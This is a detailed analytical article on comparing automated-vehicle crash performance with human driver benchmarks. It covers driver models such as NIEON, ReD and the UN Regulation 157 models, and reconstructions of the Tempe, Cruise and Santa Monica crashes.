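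The test would be whether the same driving would have been negligent in a human. The two also use this idea in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*. In the invented crash, a lawyer could argue that no reasonable person would have passed the school at 25 mph, without having to find the line of code responsible. Product liability would remain, but Koopman wants to reserve it for its more usual role and use negligence for everyday crashes, as he explains on his Safe Autonomy blog in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023).

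The proposal has the advantage of using a standard that courts already know, but the standard is still imprecise because a jury would have to decide what was reasonable in each crash. Replays could help by showing the jury how other drivers responded to the same situation in a simulator.

### Whether care includes slowing down

Koopman's argument for driving cautiously near a school applies to other visible risks. One of his examples is a Zoox robotaxi that hit the door of a parked car in January 2026 after the car's driver opened it. Zoox said the contact was unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have noticed that someone had just parked in a busy shopping district, and slowed down or moved over. He says models that begin with the conflict are useful but cannot by themselves show that a vehicle was not negligent.

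Waymo's description of its yardstick has changed. In 2022, it described NIEON as essentially an attentive driver. In June 2026, it presented its newer model, ReD, as a "careful, competent human driver benchmark for collision avoidance". It said ReD can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict.

Waymo and Koopman therefore seem to agree that a competent driver anticipates danger. But the newer model will resolve Koopman's objection only if Waymo uses it to set the simulated driver's speed before the conflict, and if that speed resembles what careful people choose.

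Koopman's standard needs a limit too. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond would have to slow to between 6 and 7 mph to be sure of stopping for a child who steps out 5 metres ahead. Nobody expects drivers to go that slowly past every parked car in a city. How much to slow down depends on how likely a child is to appear and how much delay people will accept, and two careful drivers can reasonably choose different speeds.

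### Finding the drivers

Ordinary attentive drivers are fairly easy to recruit. Investigators can take licensed drivers who regularly use similar streets, exclude anyone who is drunk or short of sleep, and keep phones out of reach. Careful and competent drivers are harder to find, because a licence shows only that someone once passed a test.

A clean record is weak evidence that a driver is safe. In the IIHS study, human drivers had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has a 78% chance of going five years without one. A driver with twice that crash rate still has a 61% chance. Excluding people with several crashes or a drunk-driving conviction is sensible, but most of those who pass that screen will do so because crashes are rare.

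Investigators could have an examiner assess each volunteer on an ordinary drive. The assessment should take place well before the replay and appear unrelated to it, so that volunteers don't treat the replay as another test. The selection criteria must also not decide the result in advance. If the examiner selects people because they drive very slowly past schools, the replay will inevitably show that careful drivers do so.

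The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition that would be easier to use. For automated lane keeping, a careful and competent driver would be one skilled enough to enter the training program for driving examiners, according to the Department for Transport. A participant in the British workshops who had taught driving for 22 years similarly proposed an experienced instructor as the benchmark. Examiner candidates and instructors know what careful driving looks like, but they may drive more carefully when someone is watching than when no one is.

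A manufacturer's test drivers would be a worse choice. They practice emergency braking and may have spent years thinking about what could go wrong in front of an automated vehicle. Like the Airbus test pilot in the ditching runs, they could show that stopping was possible, but not that it was reasonable to expect.

Age also affects the result. University students would have little driving experience, and retired volunteers might respond more slowly. Investigators could match the ages of their sample to those of people who drive on the kind of street where the crash happened, at the same time of day. They should also record who drops out because of simulator sickness, which tends to affect older people more and can leave a balanced sample too young.

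Whether the human drivers should know the area is harder to decide. A parent who takes the same street every morning knows where children cross, while a visitor has to work it out from the signs and parked cars. A robotaxi may have a detailed map and a record of thousands of earlier trips there, so there is a good argument for comparing it with people who know the area. But locals are also more likely to recognize the crash. Investigators could instead recruit people from another part of the city and let them drive the simulated street several times without incident before the test. This would also give them practice with the vehicle, since even a careful driver may stop badly with unfamiliar brakes.

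The most informative design might use two groups, one of ordinary attentive drivers and one of examiners or instructors, and start the replay early enough for both to choose their speed. If both groups slow to 18 mph outside the school, an ADS that didn't would be hard to defend. If only the examiners or instructors slow down, the replay shows how much stricter the careful standard is than ordinary practice, and a regulator or jury still has to decide whether to require it.

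Aviation investigators can choose a comparison pilot more easily because every airline pilot has trained on the type of aircraft they fly and must pass regular simulator checks, often every six months. A pilot from another airline is therefore a reasonable substitute for the one in the accident, and investigators can assume that pilot has learned the procedure. Most drivers take one test, often as teenagers, and nobody checks them again for decades.

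Airline pilots train to a common standard, but they still performed differently from one another when surprised in Landman and colleagues' experiment. Drivers share much less training and will probably vary more, so the result from any one driver, however well chosen, would be a poor basis for judging an automated vehicle.

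## Can a computer model replace the human test drivers?

A computer model can replace human test drivers only up to a point. It can drive through a reconstructed crash thousands of times, but someone must first compare it with human drivers to show that it responds as they do. The published comparisons cover only a few kinds of conflict. In one of these comparisons, a model that UN rules use to represent a competent and careful driver usually braked later than the real drivers did.

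Companies already rely on such models. Waymo, for example, used one to estimate that an attentive human would have hit the child in Santa Monica at 14 mph.

### Why developers use models

Researchers can get only one unprepared response from each driver, so testing 1,000 scenarios with 40 drivers each would take 40,000 people. Waymo says its newest model, ReD, is fully automated and could run on test sets with thousands of scenarios.

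A model also doesn't learn from one run to the next, as human drivers can. In a driving simulator study in Guelph, Canada, 52 people each faced three conflicts at intersections. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) compared ReD with these people but used only each person's first response, because response times and collision rates had changed with repetition. Two-thirds of the runs therefore couldn't be used in the comparison.

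Models also give repeatable results. A regulator with the same software and settings can check a company's result, and investigators can change the approach speed without changing anything else about the driver. If they tested the new speed on a second group of unwarned people, that group might differ from the first in other ways.

A model can give repeatable results that are wrong. If it brakes half a second too late, it will do so in every run, so more runs will not reveal the error.

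Neural networks trained on recordings of people driving can handle many kinds of traffic, but Schumann and colleagues point out that emergencies are rare in the recordings, which makes it hard to learn from them how people behave in one. Regulators and Waymo have instead used models built on explicit assumptions about how people notice and respond to danger.

### The fixed delay in UN Regulation 157

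UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains two models of a competent and careful driver. They give guidance on which collisions a human could have prevented when another car cuts in, when the car ahead brakes, and when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. Both models can brake but not steer.

The first model always responds after the same delay. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how it handles a cut-in. The simulated driver ignores a car in the next lane until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the center of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to get ready to brake, but brakes only if the time to collision (the distance between the cars divided by the closing speed) is less than 2 seconds. The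 deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared and stays there.

These numbers come largely from Japanese research on drivers. According to Olleja and colleagues, the regulation gives no reason for these particular values, although the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has published some of the background.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) and a car in the next lane at 15 (34 mph), so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. The other car leaves its wandering zone when it is 18 metres ahead. During the 1.15-second delay, the gap shrinks to 6.5 metres. The simulated driver needs about 9.5 metres to slow to the other car's speed, so it hits the other car while still going about 15 mph faster. According to the model, a careful human could not have prevented this collision, because that would have required a starting gap of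 at least 21 metres.

A driver who started braking half a second sooner would have had 11.5 metres, and would have avoided the other car with 2 metres to spare.

The delay also stays the same however abruptly the other car moves over. Suppose both cars are 1.8 metres wide and start in the centre of lanes 3.5 metres wide. If the other car drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it is only 10 centimetres over the lane line when the simulated driver starts to brake. If it moves at 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over the line and already in the driver's path. A person would probably respond sooner to the faster-moving car.

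The regulation's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both cars, then brakes in proportion to the risk. It decelerates at up to 4 metres per second squared as a precaution and at up to 6 if a collision is imminent. It brakes less hard than the first model but can start much earlier.

### NIEON and the moment of surprise

A fixed delay has to be counted from some moment, but *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no clear moment at which to "start the clock". Waymo's NIEON model starts the clock when events first contradict what the driver expected.

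A driver approaching a green light expects a car waiting on the side street to stay there. Waymo uses what it calls the ramp-up time to predict when a person would respond if the car pulls out. The ramp-up starts when the car does something unexpected, such as rolling over the stop line, and ends when the evidence should have convinced an attentive driver that the car is pulling out. A driver responds quickly if the car accelerates hard into the road, because the ramp-up is short, but later if the car creeps forward, because there is reason to doubt for longer.

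Waymo fitted these predictions to recordings of real driving. It also wrote a library of scenarios that defines what the driver initially expects and which events start and end the ramp-up. People then mark these events by hand, according to Scanlon and colleagues. Written rules should limit hindsight bias, but the people marking the events already know that the car pulled out when they judge when it first looked as if it might pull out.

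After the response time, NIEON brakes and may also swerve. Its deceleration reaches 8.3 metres per second squared in just under 0.3 seconds. In a swerve, the model steers toward a point 4 metres to the side of its original path, with limits on steering and sideways acceleration. Waymo based these limits mostly on human near-crashes. It simulates braking alone, braking with a left swerve and braking with a right swerve, and rules out swerves that would leave the road or hit a fixed object.

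This braking is considerably sharper than in Regulation 157. From 25 mph, NIEON stops about 9 metres after it starts to brake, while the regulation's first model takes about 11.5 metres. In a close case, that difference could change the conclusion about whether a human would have hit a pedestrian, even if both models responded at the same moment.

NIEON also gives one response time for each situation, so it can show whether one particular driver would have crashed, but not what proportion of attentive drivers would have.

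In the doctoral thesis *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, Olleja (2026) calls NIEON's use of context promising but objects that the model captures surprise and not urgency. The objection seems partly right. NIEON does respond sooner when evidence builds up quickly, as it often does in urgent situations. But a car that suddenly pulls out 100 metres ahead can be surprising without being urgent, and once NIEON responds, it brakes as hard for that car as for one 20 metres ahead.

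### Waymo's replays of fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has compared its system with NIEON in reconstructions of real crashes. It started with the 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where Waymo ran its robotaxi service. The company obtained records for 92 of them, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why.

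Waymo then excluded vehicles that its system could not sensibly replace, such as heavy trucks, and vehicles on roads that the system did not use, including any road with a speed limit above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes. In some of them, Waymo could replace either of two drivers, so the 2021 study ran 91 simulations.

In 52 simulations, the system replaced the initiator, the road user whose unexpected action had created the conflict. It avoided all 52 crashes without emergency braking or steering. This result is encouraging for safety but provides little evidence about how fast the system reacts, because a system that replaces a driver who ran a red light can avoid the crash simply by stopping at the light.

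In the other 39, the system replaced the responder, who had to react to someone else's unexpected action. Three of these responders were hit from behind, and the system could do nothing about it. In 20, the system avoided the crash by driving normally, for example by slowing early. Only the remaining 16 required hard braking or sharp steering.

The follow-up study, which Waymo released in 2022, put NIEON through the same 16 conflicts.

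| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented in all 16 conflicts | 12 | 10 |
| In the 7 pedestrian, cyclist and head-on conflicts | 7 | 7 |
| In the 9 intersection conflicts | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system left about 7% of the risk of serious injury in the original fatal crashes, less than half the roughly 16% that NIEON left.

There were only sixteen conflicts, and both drivers avoided a collision in ten of them. The whole difference between the drivers comes from the other six, in which a vehicle turned left across the driver's path. Waymo's system had a lower injury risk than NIEON in all six, mainly because it responded earlier. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer by the time of the impact. The result therefore covers only one kind of crash. The conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists could not show which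 driver was better, because neither driver hit anyone.

Some of Waymo's choices made the test harder for its own system. For example, it ran every part of the software with a delay that the part would exceed only 5% of the time, and such long delays are unlikely to occur in all parts at once. Other choices made the result less certain. Waymo simulated only one version of each reconstruction, even though the quality of the records varied, and the reconstructions mostly left out traffic that was not involved in the crash. All of the crashes involved only human drivers, so the test also left out any conflicts that only robotaxis get into.

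The Waymo software tested is also old. Scanlon and colleagues published the study through SAE International in April 2026 with the same results, but the simulations of Waymo's system date from the 2021 study, so those simulations are weak evidence about the cars Waymo runs now.

NIEON's most important limitation for judging a single crash is that it takes over at the start of the conflict, with the ADS's speed and position. In one of the six collisions, the simulated crash with NIEON carried a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the original crash. The original driver had been going just below the speed limit, while NIEON started at the limit because Waymo's system had been driving at that speed, and NIEON had no time to slow down.

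Scanlon and colleagues designed the test this way to isolate collision avoidance, and it makes sense for that purpose. But if a robotaxi passes a school too fast, NIEON passes it at the same speed. The model also benefits when the ADS has driven cautiously. Of the 36 responder crashes that the ADS had some chance to prevent, it prevented 20 by conflict avoidance alone, and the comparison with NIEON covers none of these.

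### How ReD works

Waymo developed ReD, short for Reference Driver, with Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands to model more of a driver's thinking than NIEON does. NIEON mainly predicts when a driver responds, while ReD also simulates how the driver plans a response and can change that plan as the situation develops. The results appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026.

The model uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience that says living things act so that what they observe matches what they expect and prefer. A driver expects to move along a lane without hitting anything. If an oncoming car swerves into the lane, that outcome becomes unlikely, and the driver looks for an action that would make it likely again.

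To compare possible plans, ReD gives each one a score called expected free energy:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value).

Pragmatic value measures how well the expected results match the driver's preferences. The driver prefers to keep up speed, stay in the lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safe distance, and avoid collisions or at least make them less severe. Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn, for example about what another car will do. Epistemic value made little difference in the published tests, where the driver had few ways to reduce the uncertainty.

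ReD repeats the following steps many times during a conflict:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from the size of its image and how fast the image is growing. If the growth is too slow, the model doesn't detect it, as a person wouldn't.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favors those that follow the rules of the road, such as staying in lane. Once the other vehicle starts breaking the rules, the model takes dangerous paths more seriously.
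3. It checks how badly the current plan would turn out and adds the result, a measure of surprise, to a running total.
4. If the total is below a threshold, it continues with the current plan. When the total reaches the threshold, it generates new plans and picks the best one it finds.

If the new plan is to brake, ReD allows 0.2 seconds for the driver's foot to move from the accelerator to the brake.

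In one simulation, ReD was following another car at 15 metres per second (34 mph), 1.5 seconds behind it, when that car braked hard. The model took 1.4 seconds to respond, which included 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise for a new plan and 0.2 seconds to change pedals. With a shorter gap and a higher speed, it perceived the braking after 0.2 seconds.

The preferences also determine whether the model brakes or swerves. Braking means losing speed, and swerving means leaving the lane. At low speeds there is little speed to lose, so ReD usually just brakes. At higher speeds it tends to swerve, often while braking. People generally seem to do something similar, but Schumann and colleagues could find no human data detailed enough to check exactly when people switch from braking to swerving.

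### How closely ReD matches people

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match people in two kinds of conflict, then tested it with the same settings on a third.

In the first, a car braked ahead, and the researchers ran 896 simulations with different speeds and distances. The model's response times grew with the distance between the cars, close to the trend in an earlier meta-analysis of many braking experiments. The model also braked harder when less time remained, as drivers did in two sets of recordings from real roads. It crashed only when it followed half a second behind the other car, a shorter gap than the human data covered.

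In the second scenario, an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane. The human data came from a simulator study at the University of Leeds, with 21 or 22 drivers for each of three versions of the scenario. When the car cut across steeply, most drivers escaped by steering toward the opposite lane. When it came only partly into their lane, they typically steered toward the shoulder. In the intermediate version, it headed straight for them, and most crashed.

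ReD reproduced this pattern. It crashed in 82% of its runs in the intermediate version and in 6% when the car came only partly into the lane. Overall, its median response times were close to the human drivers', but in the partial incursion it typically steered at least half a second later than they did.

The third test is the most informative, because the researchers had not tuned the model to it. A car turned right at a red light into the path of a driver who had a green light. In one version the car had been waiting at the line, and in the other it turned without stopping. Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with the first responses from the Guelph study, 26 for each version. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the people's. Both the people and the model avoided most collisions in the first version and often crashed in the second. ReD crashed slightly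 less often than the people in the second version, perhaps because about one person in ten hit the car without noticeably reacting and may have been distracted.

An error of 0.2 seconds is small for a driver model, but a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres in that time, which could reverse the verdict in a close case.

Other research supports the idea that people accumulate evidence before they act. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that model traffic decisions this way. Several comparisons favored these models over fixed delays, but the models did not consistently beat other kinds. Most of the publications tested their models only on the data used to fit them, so ReD's result at the intersection is better evidence than most models have.

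Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of ReD to see which ones mattered. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the model responded much too quickly and avoided every collision with the car that turned without stopping, whereas some real drivers hit it. Letting the model evaluate ten times as many plans lowered its collision rate in the intermediate incursion from 82% to 52%.

People can't consider hundreds of plans in a second, so it is reasonable to limit how many the model considers. But no one can measure that limit directly in a driver. The researchers instead tuned the model until it behaved like the people in the experiments. A different limit would produce a better or worse driver, and only human data could show which limit was more realistic.

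ReD also represents a single driver. Its results vary from run to run because it samples its predictions and plans at random, not because it simulates people with different habits or abilities. So if it crashes in 82% of its runs, that doesn't mean 82% of drivers would crash. Surprise builds up without random variation, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025). The model's response times varied less than those of real drivers.

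The tests support using ReD to represent an ordinary attentive driver, but they do not establish that it is careful and competent, as Waymo describes it. ReD behaved like the simulator participants in the Leeds and Guelph studies, including when most of them crashed. To test Waymo's description, researchers would have to compare ReD with people selected for being careful.

The tests also do not show how fast ReD would drive past a school, because the experiments set up a conflict and measured the response to it. ReD builds on an earlier model that dealt with blocked views, so it might slow down sensibly for a van that could hide a child, but researchers would have to compare it with real drivers to confirm this.

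Applying ReD to a new kind of crash also takes some preparation. For each of the three conflicts, the researchers programmed only the relevant traffic rules, such as staying in lane or giving way. They say a general version is feasible. Until one exists, whoever runs the model has to decide what the simulated driver expects of other people, which might be the main point in dispute in a crash with a child.

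Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo, which uses ReD to judge its own cars. The company has released the research code under a non-commercial license, so university researchers can test the model on new human data and look for conflicts where it fails.

### The Regulation 157 models in real near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues ran this kind of test on the two models in UN Regulation 157. They used recordings from a study in which more than 3,000 American volunteers drove with cameras and sensors in their cars. They selected 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in and the driver avoided it by braking, and excluded cases in which distraction contributed.

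The researchers worked out both cars' movements from the video and other recordings. They then removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed from that point on, and let each model respond instead.

| Result in the 38 near-crashes | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
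| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, and no crash followed | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

Without braking, 24 of the near-crashes would have become crashes, and the fixed-delay model failed to prevent three of them, or about 13%. In all three, the other car had moved sideways relatively fast, which is when one would expect a fixed delay to cause trouble. Most of the real drivers had begun to slow while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, but the model did so in only about a third of the cases in which it braked.

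By contrast, the Fuzzy Safety Model braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver in five near-crashes, and in one it responded to a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary motorway traffic in which the model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane line. They conclude that the fixed-delay model seems "neither competent nor careful" and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be too careful.

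The fixed-delay model's three crashes make it look somewhat worse than it is, because the researchers selected only events in which the driver had avoided a crash, which guaranteed the humans a perfect record. This selection affects the timing less, because only three of the 685 cut-ins in the original search were crashes, and including them would have barely changed the typical response.

How the researchers timed the drivers may matter more. They counted a driver as responding once the car was slowing by 0.2 metres per second squared, which can happen when the driver just lifts a foot off the accelerator. Part of the half-second difference may therefore be the time drivers took to move their foot from the accelerator to the brake. Also, two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the study included no cases in which drivers steered to escape.

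Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat either model as a careful human. If a model brakes too late, regulators may excuse an ADS for a crash that most attentive drivers would have avoided, like the one in the worked example with the 18-metre gap. If it brakes too early, they may blame an ADS for a crash that almost nobody could have prevented. In his thesis, Olleja adds that developers may treat the models as the target and consider a system good enough once it beats them, although the regulation offers the models only as guidance.

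### Which conflicts have human data

A model is most credible in the types of conflict where researchers have compared it with drivers who did not know a conflict was coming. The comparisons for these models cover four situations.

| Conflict | Human data | Model compared |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | Many braking experiments, and recordings from real roads | ReD, tuned to match |
| A car cuts in from the next lane | 38 near-crashes on American roads | Both Regulation 157 models |
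| An oncoming car enters the lane | 21 or 22 simulator drivers for each of three versions | ReD, tuned to match |
| A car turns right into the driver's path | 26 simulator drivers for each of two versions | ReD, without further tuning |

The American simulator and test-track experiments in which a car intruded at an intersection could provide a fifth. They would be particularly useful for showing whether a model matches people both in a simulator and in a real car. A model tuned only to simulator drivers will copy any errors that the simulator causes, such as braking too gently or too soon.

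None of the four comparisons involved a pedestrian. Waymo has fitted NIEON's response times to recordings of a wide range of scenarios, but in the Chandler study it compared the model only with its own system and the original drivers, some of whom the police had reported as impaired. The study therefore doesn't show how attentive people would have done in the same conflicts. To test how people respond to a child who runs out from behind a parked car, researchers would need drivers who meet the child without warning, after choosing their own speed on the approach.

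Investigators can use both human drivers and a model. After a disputed crash, they could have 40 people drive the reconstruction without warning them of the crash, and run the model through the same event. If the model's speed, response time and braking are typical of the group, investigators can use it to run the many versions of the crash that volunteers could not cover. If the model typically brakes half a second before or after the people do, investigators should correct it before relying on the extra runs.

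## What would a human driver have done in actual automated-vehicle crashes?

None of the published tests comparing driver models with real people involved a pedestrian, but three of the best-known automated-vehicle crashes did. In Tempe in 2018, an attentive driver would probably have avoided the pedestrian or at least hit her at a lower speed. In San Francisco in 2023, an attentive driver would almost certainly not have dragged an injured woman along the road after stopping. In Santa Monica in 2026, a human driving at the robotaxi's approach speed might well have hit the child harder, but one driving 5 mph slower could have stopped in time.

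These answers come from arithmetic, expert judgment and Waymo's model. Nobody seems to have tested unwarned drivers in a replay of any of the three crashes.

### How far a driver could see in Tempe

The Uber test vehicle was driving itself at night when it killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road, far from an intersection. Its backup operator was looking away from the road in the seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator "would likely have had sufficient time to detect and react" to the pedestrian, and so avoid her or reduce the force of the impact. Green, whose review of braking times put the response to a surprise at 1.5 seconds, disputes this finding in *Death By Uber 4* and believes that some normal drivers would not have avoided the collision.

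They could disagree because the outcome depends on how far away a driver could have seen the pedestrian. At 43 mph, about the speed of the Uber vehicle, a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 55 metres to stop. A driver who recognized her at that distance would just have avoided her, but one who recognized her at 40 metres would have hit her at 33 mph. She was hard to see because the bicycle had no lights or reflectors. According to Green, the NTSB found a flaw in how the Tempe police handled sight distance but otherwise accepted most of their report.

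A dashcam video doesn't reliably show how visible she was from the driver's seat. A better test would use the same model of vehicle, with the same headlights, on the same street at the same hour. Someone would walk a similar bicycle across the road, and people in the driver's seat would say when they first noticed anything ahead. They should not know to look for a pedestrian.

The claim that an attentive driver would have reduced the force of the impact is easier to defend. Even a driver who recognized the pedestrian only 2 seconds before impact, from 38 metres away, would have had time to slow to 34 mph.

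The ADS had much longer than that. Green says that it registered an object about five seconds before the impact but took more than four seconds to identify it as a pedestrian. It recognized her with 1.2 seconds left, then waited another second before alerting the operator, a delay that Uber had built in to reduce false alarms. At 43 mph, a car covers 96 metres in five seconds and can brake to a stop in 26 metres. We can therefore conclude that the ADS should have done better without knowing what a human would have done.

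The operator is harder to judge. She had already completed the same test route 72 times, and Green argues that nobody could have kept watching closely for 73 circuits. A replay meant to judge her, rather than the ADS, would need participants who had spent hours watching the car drive itself. They would probably fail to notice the pedestrian more often than participants who were driving.

### The impacts and the dragging in San Francisco

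On the night of October 2, 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began crossing the far side of the intersection against her signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, knocking her into the robotaxi's path, and fled.

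In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together the timeline from a law firm's report and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both commissioned by Cruise.

| Seconds before the robotaxi hit her | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | She stepped into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 | She left the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
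| 0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The software ordered braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her | 18.6 mph |

Exponent found that the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if it had started braking as she entered its lane, but judged that a reasonable human driver could not have reacted that fast. This seems right if reaction time is counted from the moment she entered the lane. Assuming it braked at 7 metres per second squared, the robotaxi needed about 4.8 of the available 6.6 metres to stop, so a driver would have had only 0.2 seconds to respond.

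But a driver had a good reason to brake two seconds earlier, when the Nissan hit someone in the next lane. On the same assumptions, anyone who started braking within about 2.3 seconds after that collision would have stopped in time. That is plenty of time for an attentive driver, even a surprised one. Nobody knows how many drivers would have braked at once, rather than staring at the accident or assuming that it would stay in the other lane. Exponent acknowledged that at least some would have braked or swerved.

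A replay could measure this proportion, and it would be unusually easy to justify because the Nissan and the pedestrian don't seem to have been responding to the robotaxi. They could follow their recorded paths whatever the new driver did.

The replay could also start as the light turned green. The robotaxi gained 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. A driver who did so would have been further back when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. But real drivers don't always obey the law, and the Nissan's driver, who had much the same view, hit her without braking first.

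Koopman criticizes Exponent for changing its standard of comparison from one part of the crash to another. Exponent excuses the late braking because a human could not have reacted in time, while acknowledging that a machine could have. Elsewhere, it judges the robotaxi by the limits of its own software. Investigators can avoid this by choosing the human benchmark before they see the results.

These difficulties don't affect the judgment about what happened next. The robotaxi ran over the pedestrian and stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again, because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was directing the car to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent wrote that an alert and attentive human "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

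That conclusion is convincing without a simulator because it doesn't depend on a few tenths of a second or on how far the driver could see, and because it came from a report that Cruise paid for. A comparison that ended at impact, as Waymo's published estimate for Santa Monica does, would have left out the dragging.

### What happened in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school. On March 3, the NTSB released preliminary facts based partly on video from the car and a school security camera.

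The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at a stop sign in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. Five vehicles were queuing for the intersection in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went around to its front and ran across the road between it and the fourth, a large Chevrolet Suburban SUV. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

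The speed limit there was 25 mph. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before where the car hit her. It was a clear, dry morning.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation five days after the crash, differs slightly from the NTSB's account. It says that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV and that several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The NTSB's account is later and draws on video, so a replay should put the Suburban in a queue. This could affect the result, because a double-parked car outside a school suggests that a child is getting out, whereas drivers may expect people in a queue at a stop sign to stay in their cars.

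The robotaxi stopped almost immediately after the impact. A Waymo employee in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police. NHTSA is also examining the response after the impact, but nothing in the preliminary facts resembles what the Cruise vehicle did.

Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion. In November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the crash without reporting an outcome. It mainly covered a new inquiry into whether Waymo had fixed a fault that let its cars pass stopped school buses. That inquiry may show something about how the fleet behaves around children, but not whether this car was going too fast on 24th Street.

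### What the 14 mph estimate implies

Waymo said its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the car's quick braking may have spared her a worse injury.

Waymo's post didn't name the model, but it was probably NIEON. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links the claim to a September 2022 Waymo post, when the company was promoting NIEON. Waymo's newer model, ReD, didn't come out until June 2026. The company didn't publish the response time or braking of the model it used, or the distance at which the child appeared.

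The three speeds can still be used to estimate how much later the human starts braking than the car. If both brake at a constant 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, which takes 0.3 seconds to cover at 17 mph.

Waymo's claim implies that its car responded about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have, which is believable. The estimate depends on the assumed braking. If the human's braking builds up gradually to a higher peak, as NIEON's does, while the car brakes as before, the difference is about 0.2 seconds.

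Some of the difference may come from where the sensors are. A sensor at the front of a car can see into a gap between two vehicles before the driver can, because the driver sits about 2 metres further back. At 17 mph, the sensor could see into the gap up to a quarter of a second earlier. That would be a real advantage for the automated vehicle, but it has little to do with how quickly a person reacts.

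Next, suppose the human is just as slow to respond but approaches at a lower speed, and the child appears at the same distance. The result depends slightly on how long the robotaxi took to start braking, which Waymo hasn't disclosed, so the table shows three possibilities. In all of them, a human approaching at 17 mph hits the child at 14 mph.

| Time the robotaxi took to start braking | Distance at which the child appears | Human's response time | Human approaching at 15 mph | Human approaching at 12 mph |
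|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 5.1 m | 0.5 s | Hits at 10 mph | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 0.5 s | 7.4 m | 0.8 s | Hits at 9 mph | Stops 1.1 m short |
| 0.8 s | 9.7 m | 1.1 s | Hits at 8 mph | Stops 1.7 m short |

The driver at 12 mph stops just short of the child unless the robotaxi took less than about 0.03 seconds to start braking, which is hardly possible. That driver also stops in time with NIEON's braking and the smaller difference in response time.

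An attentive human driver approaching at 15 mph or more would have hit the child harder than the robotaxi did; 15 mph was the limit in the zone that the robotaxi had just left. At about 14 mph, the impacts would have been equally hard, and at 13 mph or less, the human would have done better. A difference of 2 or 3 mph in how fast a careful person drives past a line of cars near a school is therefore enough to reverse the result.

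These calculations rest on assumptions that are not Waymo's: "under 6 mph" means exactly 6, both drivers brake at full force from the first instant, and a slower driver responds no sooner than a faster one. A driver who has slowed down because of the children may already have a foot over the brake, and would then do better than the table shows.

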